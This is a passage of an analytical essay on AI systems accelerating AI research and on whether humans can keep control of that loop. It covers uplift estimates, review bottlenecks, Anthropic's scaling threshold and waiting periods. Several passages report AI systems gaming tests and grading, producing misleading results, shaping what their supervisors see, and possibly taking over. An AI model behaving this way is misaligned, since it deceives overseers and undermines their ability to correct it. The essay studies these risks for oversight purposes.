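A large supply of AI researchers could accelerate progress for a long time with the same computers if the first estimate is right, but not if the second is, because the extra researchers would soon lack the computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company and year, and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. The one-third assumption would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside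 the companies knows whether it did.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, used these ideas to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher there. The calculation has four steps:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI.
2. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. The growth of compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
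3. Researchers need both labour and experiments to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at the old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift today may be about 10 times.

A tenfold uplift here means a researcher does everything ten times as fast. That is worth more than a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

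The first step relies on METR's estimate of the pace, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, as Redwood Research assumes, a pace of 2 requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, since two-thirds of 2.5 plus one-third of 1 is 2. At a pace of 1.3, algorithms have to improve about 1.45 times as fast, and labour has to rise 2.1 times. At a pace of 3, algorithms have to improve 4 times as fast, and labour has to rise 16 times. The uncertainty in METR's estimate therefore grows considerably before the calculation includes diminishing returns.

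The share of progress that comes from algorithms is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms supply between 42 and 60 percent of progress, and they would have to improve 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast to double the overall pace. Most of that range is at or above the top of Cotra's. Cotra chose a lower range partly because AI may not be responsible for all the acceleration.

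The third step depends on how much labour matters compared with experiments. Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55 for labour, but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The required rise in labour varies enormously over that range:

| Weight of labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
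| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

All of these numbers come from Cobb-Douglas formulas. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments were 0.5 instead of 1, with equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double the speed at which researchers improve algorithms. A speed-up of 2.5 would then require more compute for experiments than the old trend would have provided, so either Anthropic has found much more compute for experiments or the pace hasn't doubled for the reasons Cotra gives.

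More compute for experiments would also lower the answer in the Cobb-Douglas case. If Anthropic had twice as much as the old trend implies, the middle figure in the table would fall from 6.3 to about 3.1. METR found that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't completely rule out extra compute for experiments, because a company can move computers from one use to another.

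Cotra's final adjustment is the hardest to check. In Cunningham and colleagues' central calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required twice the effort to keep the same pace. If algorithms now improve at twice the old pace, efficiency moves further ahead of its old trend over time, and effort must do the same. With equal weights on labour and compute, and no additional compute, the required increase in labour would be 4 times at the start, about 7 times after three months and 12 times after six. If algorithms improve at three times the old pace, the required increase would be 9 times at the start, 27 times after three months and 81 times after six.

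A figure of 81 is hard to believe, so probably either the higher pace hasn't lasted six months under those conditions or ideas don't get harder to find so quickly. If ideas don't get harder to find at all, the answer stays between 4 and 9. Cotra's 10 is a reasonable middle figure, but the method can give almost any figure from 2 to several dozen. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's result, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

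The assumption about staff numbers matters less than it may seem. If Anthropic had twice as many researchers as the old trend predicts, the uplift required from AI would fall from 10, but not as far as 5, because doubling the number of researchers achieves less than doubling the speed of the same researchers.

According to Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times as fast only if the parts of their job that haven't sped up used to take a tenth of their time or less. If thinking, meetings and review took half their time and are no faster now, a tenfold uplift isn't possible with the same mix of work. So if Cotra is right about the tenfold uplift, either AI has sped up those parts too or researchers now do less of them for each result.

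### Whether each gain leads to a larger one

AI may be speeding up research a great deal without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. Burtsev separates the two with what he calls a recursive reproduction number. It works rather like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

As before, $a$ is the potential gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, and the closure $\chi$ is the share of that gain that is realized. The difficulty $\sigma$ is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

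Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 3 percent more productive but also makes the next improvement 2 percent harder to find. If research achieves half of the potential gain, $\mathcal{R}$ is $0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$, and the effect dies away. If it achieves 80 percent, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2, and the effect grows.

Closure can be high even when people are involved at every step and do much of the work. A careful reviewer might even raise it by catching a faulty change before it spoils a training run. But closure can also depend on how many changes need checking. If AI produces 400 promising changes a week and a team can check only 100, most will go unused, and a team that used to keep up will now limit the pace.

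The fourth quantity in Burtsev's model, the delay, is the time it takes for a better AI to make the research behind its successor more productive. The delay limits how fast the gains can grow, but it doesn't affect whether $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$ and a delay of six months, the gains can grow by at most 20 percent every six months, or 44 percent a year, however much research the laboratory does in between. With a three-month delay, they could more than double in a year.

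Human steps can therefore slow the loop in two ways. If reviewers take an extra month but eventually approve every good change, they lengthen the delay, but a self-amplifying process stays self-amplifying. If they are so overloaded that good changes never get used, they lower closure and may bring $\mathcal{R}$ below 1. The difference matters to anyone who wants people to act as a brake, because a longer delay slows the process without stopping it.

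A bottleneck at one company may do little to slow the others. In Burtsev's model, companies learn from one another's improvements. Suppose two companies each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.8, so neither could sustain the process alone. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, their combined $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1, and gains grow as they pass between the companies.

Nobody has yet measured the gain, the closure or the difficulty at a real laboratory. Burtsev chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour, not to describe the world in 2026. In one of his scenarios, $\mathcal{R}$ never gets above 1. In the others, progress eventually becomes so difficult that $\mathcal{R}$ falls below 1, because he assumes a fixed limit to what one approach to AI can achieve. A new approach could raise that limit and start another period of rapid growth.

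### A first attempt to put numbers on it

Cunningham and colleagues arrived at a similar threshold and tried to estimate it from data. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with a constant number of people and a constant amount of compute. This definition leaves room for people in the loop, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on adding more of them. Their condition multiplies three effects:

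$$\text{return to research} \times \text{AI's effect on research} \times \text{algorithms' effect on AI} > 1.$$

They use a value of 1 for the first effect, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have grown at about the same rate. They use 6.5 for the third, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with compute. The second effect then has to be greater than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that an AI scoring one point higher on the index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

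Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made no difference at the start and quadrupled productivity by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since $1.09^{16}$ is close to 4. The process was therefore not self-sustaining over that period, even if we accept the staff's figure, which probably exaggerates the uplift.

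The true figure may well have been lower than 9 percent, because the staff were estimating their own output and research also depends on experiments. If labour has a weight of one-half, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, an increase of 4 to 5 percent per point. But the recent rate could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the uplift rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each point added 19 percent to what researchers could do, or 9 percent to research effort at the same weight. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

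In a July note for METR (2026) summarising the paper, two of its authors list several possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's later assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't see whether METR considered human review a serious one.

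### What would still take time without people

If AI did every human step instantly, a laboratory would still have to wait for its computers. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend entirely on the availability of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine having abundant intellectual labour. Most said that the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said it already was, because there was a backlog of experiments waiting for computers.

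Forethought has also estimated that if AI took over AI research completely, software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median estimate of 8 times. Even 32 times is far below what one might expect from millions of tireless researchers, and scarce compute is a large part of the reason.

Amdahl's law applies to computing as well as to people. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to one process and half to another, and AI makes the second process 100 times as efficient. The run still needs about half as much compute as before, because the first process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test and then has to wait for progress on the rest. Some parts can also improve only so far. If code already uses a chip at 50 percent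 of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, even brilliant new methods would bring limited gains until a company had enough computing power to exploit them. But the pattern may just reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies that expected to build bigger models had good reason to look for methods that suited those models.

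For now, Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by itself makes research effort about 1.6 times as large if compute has a weight of 0.45. A laboratory could therefore keep progressing for some time even if its people got no faster and AI took over no more of their work. But new computers need chips, electricity and buildings, which take longer to produce than software. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. People with no role in AI research can therefore slow it considerably by opposing data centres near their homes.

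### Two readings of a human bottleneck

The slow human step could be good news for the people who do it. Their work becomes more valuable as AI improves, because each extra hour of it allows more AI work to go ahead. A company might hire more reviewers and pay them better, which is roughly what happened to engineers in chip design.

But when an hour of human work is very valuable to a company, the company also has a strong reason to automate it. In the review example, the job takes 71 minutes with a human reviewer and would take 12 if AI could do the review as quickly as everything else. Making the AI twice as fast at writing and testing would save only five or six minutes, so a company that wants to move faster should work on automating the review first. Anthropic suggests that spotting and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. For now, its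 automated Claude reviewer adds to human review instead of replacing it, but the more errors it catches, the harder it will be to justify waiting for a person.

Whether a company gains from dropping the human review depends on what the reviewer catches. Suppose a review takes an hour, and without it one more serious mistake gets through in every 100 changes. If each mistake takes 50 hours to find and repair, that averages half an hour per change, so dropping the review saves time. If each takes 200 hours, the average is two hours per change and the review is worth keeping. This calculation includes only the company's own time. If some mistakes would mainly harm customers or the public, the company might drop the review sooner than those people would want.

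Both readings are partly right, but they apply at different times. People are necessary until AI can do their step well enough, and until then the company has a growing incentive to find an AI that can. The equations for complementary inputs describe only this first period, because they are based on the assumption that AI can't do the human step, which researchers in a laboratory are trying to change.

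A shortage of compute would weaken this pressure. If four of the original ten hours go to an experiment that AI can't speed up, the job takes about 5.1 hours with an hour of human review and about 4.1 without it. Automating the review then saves a fifth of the time, compared with more than four-fifths in the earlier example. If the reviewer can read the code while the experiment is running, automating the review saves no time. Companies can therefore keep human checks most easily when their researchers are already waiting for computers, and keeping them becomes harder if experiments get shorter.

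## Whether people can control a loop whose work they no longer do

If AI companies remove the slow human steps, people could still own the computers, sit on the boards and write the laws. They would have authority over the loop without doing any of its work, just as a government minister can block a model without having seen training code. How much control that authority would give them depends on how far control comes from doing the work.

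### Why doing the work gives people some control

The argument that people have to take part in order to stay in control has five steps:

1. People who do a piece of work understand it.
2. People who understand it can notice when it goes wrong.
3. People whose work an employer needs can refuse to do it.
4. AI is taking over the work.
5. So people lose the understanding, the chance to catch errors and the power to refuse, and control goes with them.

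The first premise is mostly true of research. Someone who has spent a month on the code that computes a reward knows which parts are fragile and which results looked odd, and much of this never gets into a report. Colleagues learn it by working together. An employee quoted by Anthropic says people there used to rely on each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Claude does these jobs faster, but nobody learns what a colleague is working on. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the documents for its stock-market listing that as Claude does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes".

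But people learn little about the rest of the work by doing a small piece of it. The former marketer who wrote rubrics for Mercor never found out whose model she was training. People also miss errors in work they know well. Anthropic's engineers missed bugs in their own code that an automated reviewer later found. So people probably get worse at catching mistakes when they stop doing the work, but they were never as good at it as the argument suggests.

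A person needs no special insight to refuse a task, and refusing works if the employer can't easily do without them. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, some of them resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. If AI had been doing the work, the employees could have signed the same letter, but Google would have had less to lose by ignoring it. An AI can also refuse a task, but its developer trains it to refuse some things and not others, so its refusals are a poor check on the developer.

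Anthropic expects that if AI does most of the development while people still set directions, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A chief executive with a bad plan would then have to persuade only 100 people, and could hire people likely to go along with it.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. For example, a government's need for taxpayers and soldiers limits how it can treat them.

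If AI can do the work, the second reason goes away, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the first to weaken too. People who earn less have less to spend, and companies that earn more can use the money to influence politics and the media. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone, because each employer replaces workers for ordinary commercial reasons and each government adopts AI because its rivals do.

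The need for people's help can limit government surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and still relied on well over 100,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million. All of those people had to be willing to help. An AI system that reads every message needs only a small staff. Anthropic lists the surveillance of whole populations among the harmful uses it fears.

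Oil-producing countries offer some evidence about what happens when a state no longer depends on its people's work. Several governments that rely on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that laws and habits people established while the state needed their work can survive after it no longer does.

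Societies also look after many people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners. Pensioners do well partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Both reasons would remain if AI took over the work. However, pensioners live among workers who share their interests, and no society has yet operated with almost no workers. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real source of human influence, but nobody has measured how much of the good that institutions do comes from it.

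### Faults that pass from one model to the next

People who leave the work may also miss a fault that each model passes to the next. For example, the coding model that learned to pass the easy tests and leave the hard part undone might write practice problems for the next model or grade its answers. In doing so, it may treat half-finished programs as good work. The next model could then learn the same behavior in training and grade a third model's answers.

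A simple model shows when such faults would build up. Let $d_n$ be the size of the fault in generation $n$. Suppose that the next model inherits $k$ times that fault, that training adds a new fault of size $e$, and that people find and remove a share $c$ of the total before anyone uses the model. Then

$$d_{n+1} = (1-c)(k\,d_n + e).$$

In this example, the first model has no fault and $e = 1$. If each model passes on exactly the fault it has ($k = 1$) and nobody removes any of it, the fault reaches 12 after twelve rounds. If each successor amplifies the fault it inherits by a fifth ($k = 1.2$), the fault reaches almost 40. With $k = 1.2$, if people remove a quarter of the fault every round, it never exceeds 7.5. They have to remove more than a sixth every round to stop it from growing without limit.

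People therefore don't need to catch everything, as long as they catch enough in every round. But the calculation treats all faults alike. If people can't recognise a certain kind of fault, $c$ is zero for that kind, no matter how carefully they check everything else.

Nobody knows the value of $k$ for a real laboratory, and it could be below 1. Training might remove old faults faster than it adds new ones. In Weco's eight-day experiment, the final agent produced misleading speedups less often than the original, although nobody had selected for that.

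Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human judgments, gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026. Forbes Australia (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. One capable model with the wrong aims could be enough for a takeover, even if no fault compounds over many generations. But the loop makes the problem worse if models do more of the grading and people have less time to investigate a suspicious score.

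The three-year figure is Christiano's judgment, and he gave no calculation that others could check. His view still deserves weight, partly because in his 2022 exchange with Soares he was the one who expected gradual change with plenty of economic warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a more reassuring conclusion, agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. Both could be right, since METR was assessing existing models and Christiano was talking about future ones.

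### Boards and governments that direct other people's work

One reply is that people often direct work they don't do. Hospital trustees can't perform surgery, and few airline shareholders could fly a plane. They judge the results, ask a second expert when they doubt the first, and stop paying if they are dissatisfied. By this reasoning, the owners of an AI company don't need to write its training code to control it.

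In November 2023, OpenAI's board found out how much its authority depended on the people who did the work. It had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. If AI had been doing most of the work, the staff's threat would have been weaker and the board's decision might have stood.

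Automation could therefore give owners and directors more control over their companies, at least while the AI does what they tell it. It would take control away from employees and from anybody who relies on employees to object. The first step of the argument is about people in general, but some people could gain power over the loop while most lose it.

AI research is also harder to direct from outside than surgery or flying, partly because of its speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule and a new model arrives every six months, the rule will come into force four models after the one that prompted it.

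A company's own leaders can also be too slow. In its first listing document, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later, as Zinner reports, it added that this had already happened. If the people with the best data notice a change in pace only after it happens, a board that meets every few months is unlikely to notice it sooner.

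Outsiders may also be unable to follow the work. Hospital trustees who don't understand surgery can ask one surgeon about another. If AI does the research and also writes the reports, a director who wants a second opinion may have to ask another copy of the same model. AI research could be easier to follow than human research in one respect, because software can record every step an agent takes. Anthropic's plan for a more automated laboratory is to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Such records would help an investigator who knew what to look for, but nobody could read all of them.

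Outside review has had some effect. When METR reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report's public version. But METR has only the access a company grants, and the company can withhold METR's findings, as Anthropic did in November. Mowshowitz supports Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give elected politicians the full report.

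An owner or a government can also cut off a laboratory's computers without understanding the research, but knowing when to do so is hard. A board that can stop the work but can't follow it will have to act on someone else's warning, or will stop the work too early or too late. Researchers and companies have proposed at least four ways to keep people better informed and better able to act, or to give them more time.

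### AI built to do research with people

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, propose keeping people in the work by building AI that collaborates well with them. They point out that models became good at coding because companies set out to improve their coding. Companies could do the same with collaboration by first creating benchmarks for how well a model works with a human researcher, then finding training data and methods that raise the scores.

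The collaboration would cover the whole research cycle. A person and an AI would together choose a problem, define success, think of methods, plan and run the experiments, and work out why some failed. Weston and Foerster want this to produce better research rather than more papers per week, and they want people to learn from it so that human abilities improve along with the AI's.

In the best case, people and AI working together would be faster as well as safer. They are good at different things, and the big advances in AI have taken researchers many small steps and wrong turns. Working together should speed up that search, and people would have a chance to redirect the research at every step. Some support for this came from Anthropic early in 2026, when researchers' strong choices of a next step beat the model's suggestions about four times out of five.

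Weston and Foerster's claim about speed depends on AI not yet being ready to do research alone, which becomes less true every few months. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they accept that success would produce a superintelligent system able to improve itself. Once AI no longer benefits from a human partner, a company would keep people involved only if it valued safety enough to accept slower work.

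Weston and Foerster hope people will be "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of decisions. But training AI to be a good colleague can't make people necessary, because it doesn't affect whether AI can do their part or whether a rule forbids AI to do it. Engelbart's experience with tools that were supposed to improve their users also suggests that the AI in such a partnership may improve much faster than the people.

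A collaboration benchmark could also mislead, since a model might score well because people enjoy working with it and feel involved, even if they contribute nothing. A laboratory could check for this by comparing the pair's results with those of the AI alone, then testing what the person can do without help. If the pair does no better and the person has learned nothing, the score doesn't reflect real collaboration.

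Weston and Foerster also argue for publishing AI research openly, so that others can verify and build on it. Openness would help outsiders follow the work, but it would also help competitors, so companies have a strong reason to resist it.

### Guiding agents while they work

Under a more modest proposal, agents would still do the research, but people would guide them along the way instead of reviewing the result at the end. Reviewing at the end works fairly well when the goal is fixed, such as making a piece of code run faster. It works badly for exploratory research, where researchers follow up an odd result without knowing where it will lead. The finished report may look fine even if the agents chose the wrong direction early on.

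Suppose a group of agents makes five successive decisions and follows all three options at each one. They end up with 243 lines of research. If one of the first three options rests on a misread result, the 81 lines that follow from it are worthless. A reviewer at the end has 243 results to examine, while one who checked after the first decision would have had only three.

To control a loop whose work they no longer do, people need tools that barely exist yet. The tools would have to show which decisions the agents made, which options they rejected and why, and let a person step in without halting everything else. Researchers who already supervise agents this way report that the agents often use standard techniques from their training when a project needs new ones, scale up an experiment before anyone understands the small version, and turn a single finding into a general rule. A person who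 knows the project can correct each of these mistakes in a minute if they see it early.

At its best, guidance would prevent wasted work and keep researchers skilled, since they would still be making choices and seeing the results. It might especially help safety research, much of which is exploratory and so harder to automate safely with a fixed score.

The main objection to human control is that people don't have enough attention. If a group of agents makes 40 decisions an hour and a person can think properly about only four, someone has to choose which four. If the agents choose, they determine what their supervisor sees, as they also do when they summarize their work. And if agents eventually make better choices than people, each intervention will make the research worse, unless it concerns what the research is for.

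A tired supervisor may also start to approve everything. Suppose one change in 200 contains a serious fault. A reviewer who approves every change unread is right 99.5 percent of the time, so a long record of good approvals is no evidence that anyone is checking. The workload can make approving without checking almost unavoidable, since someone who has to review 100 changes in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

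Airport security systems sometimes add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener notices. A laboratory could test its reviewers the same way, by slipping known faults into the changes they review and publishing the share they catch. It could also report how often a reviewer's rejection stopped a change. If reviewers catch few of the planted faults, or if the company regularly overrules them, their approval has become a formality.

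### Raising human intelligence between rounds

*The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) proposes preventing an intelligence gap between people and machines. A self-improving AI would raise its own intelligence in steps. At each step, it would devise a test to compare itself with people and find a way to raise human intelligence to its own level before moving on. The AI would treat this as part of improving itself. It could raise human intelligence through drugs, implants or other physical changes to the brain.

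If this worked, people would become vastly more intelligent than their ancestors but remain about equal to the AI, so nobody would have to control a system far more intelligent than themselves. Cortese thinks this would also avoid a problem in other plans for safe AI, which is how to give a system goals that stay the same however often it rewrites itself. An AI among equals could develop its own values, because it would have no overwhelming advantage over anyone.

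Cortese acknowledges that software is much easier to change than a brain. An AI can edit a file, whereas a doctor has to know both what to change in the brain and how to change it physically. He also worries that a person whose brain changed too quickly might not be the same person afterwards. He proposes gradually replacing parts of the brain with computer simulations until human minds are software too, though no one can do this at present.

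The wait would be very long even with more ordinary methods. A new medicine commonly takes about ten years to reach patients. If an AI could otherwise improve every six months, adding a ten-year human step would make each round more than twenty times as long. The first company to skip the step would soon be far ahead. Somebody would also have to decide whether equality means raising the intelligence of eight billion people or of a few thousand researchers, who would then be far more intelligent than everyone else.

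Cortese hoped to avoid relying on a goal that never decays, but his plan needs at least one, because the AI has to keep the rule about waiting for people through every rewrite of itself. The plan also treats control as roughly the same as intelligence, but equally intelligent parties can have very unequal power if one of them owns the computers. OpenAI's directors were presumably as intelligent in the week they lost as in the week before.

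### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The proposals so far try to change what people do in the loop. A company can instead decide in advance to take extra precautions if a certain development occurs. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for automated research and development.

According to Zinner, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, which the policy defines as making two years of baseline progress in one. The company must compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must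 seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic said it reworded an earlier version of the threshold because readers could have taken it to mean either a doubling of progress in AI or a doubling of its researchers' productivity. Under the second reading, Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by March, when its staff were already reporting a fourfold gain in their own output.

Even with the clearer wording, people who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed.

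| When (2026) | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic could plausibly have crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | It looks as if Anthropic has already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, though this is uncertain |
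| 10 November | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR thought a crossing by July was plausible, but most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not happened by then. Cotra was giving her own opinion, based on the public version of METR's assessment, and was writing about the pace in the autumn.

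Anthropic's last two statements are consistent, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction. The policy sensibly allows a decision based on expectations. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is months old, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it was not free to discuss.

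Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do. These goals include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the aims it intended, and recording development work. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

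The person who led the work on this version of the policy explains the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Earlier versions easily gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone under certain conditions, although it had always kept the right to revise the policy if competitors made no similar commitments. The new version is more candid about this. It also let Anthropic keep accelerating while it was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced that it had met a threshold for dramatic acceleration.

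A threshold like this is useful mainly as a warning. It forces a company to measure something it might prefer not to know and to publish the result, which investors, journalists and legislators can then act on. It is a weak means of control because the same company defines the threshold, holds the data, judges whether the threshold has been crossed and decides what happens next.

### Waiting periods and the conditions for a pause

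According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has also said that for the industry to slow down or pause together, the leading laboratories would have to take part and there would need to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. Anthropic mentioned arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told the magazine he didn't think the statement was a genuine call to slow down.

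Such a pause might need inspections like those under the missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Inspectors could count missiles, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one, because the same computers could be running the model for customers instead.

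Amodei's position became firmer during the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei thinks a stop would give up great benefits and let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He wants laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The laws would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and require a slower pace at the frontier in general.

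The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to the loop. Anthropic has adopted a version of it, as Parekh (2026) describes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

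A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which may be why it would choose a much shorter wait for itself than the one it wants for everyone. Suppose each round of the loop normally takes six months and improves the models by 20 percent. In three years, a company with no wait gets through six rounds, and its models become about three times as capable. A competitor that adds 14 days to each round finishes about 8 percent behind. If it adds 90 days, it gets through only four rounds and finishes about 30 percent behind, but if every company adds 90 days, none falls behind the others by waiting.

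A fixed wait also has more effect as the loop gets faster. If the rest of a round took only two weeks, a 14-day wait would halve the pace, and a 90-day wait would make each round about seven times as long. So the 14-day rule does little at present but could slow the loop considerably later, if Anthropic still follows it when waiting is a bigger sacrifice. These figures assume that all work stops during the wait, but a company can keep working with its previous model.

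The delay is useful only if people do something with it. Two weeks is enough for a team to run tests it has already prepared, but probably not enough to investigate a strange result. METR needed eleven weeks to study one company. Somebody must also be able to extend the wait if the results are bad. If every model passes on the fifteenth day whatever the testers find, the speed limit will be another approval that nobody takes seriously. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* similarly says the purpose of slowing down is to allow time for other precautions, such as better AI alignment and tighter security at biological laboratories.

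Competition discourages any such delay. Amodei replies that companies can also compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

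Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. This is a bad trade if even the safest practices available are far from adequate, as he believes. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, but says the example would be less powerful.

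Markets may tolerate small delays. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a 14-day wait costs the company little. Investors might react very differently to a 90-day wait that applied to Anthropic alone.

A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but politicians have to want to pass one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and that Democrats, who favour it more, take control of both houses of Congress in January. The White House may still resist. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, even though he hopes to keep China behind by maintaining US limits on chip exports.

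EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January. If the company keeps to its plan, it will also be starting to pretrain its next model by then.
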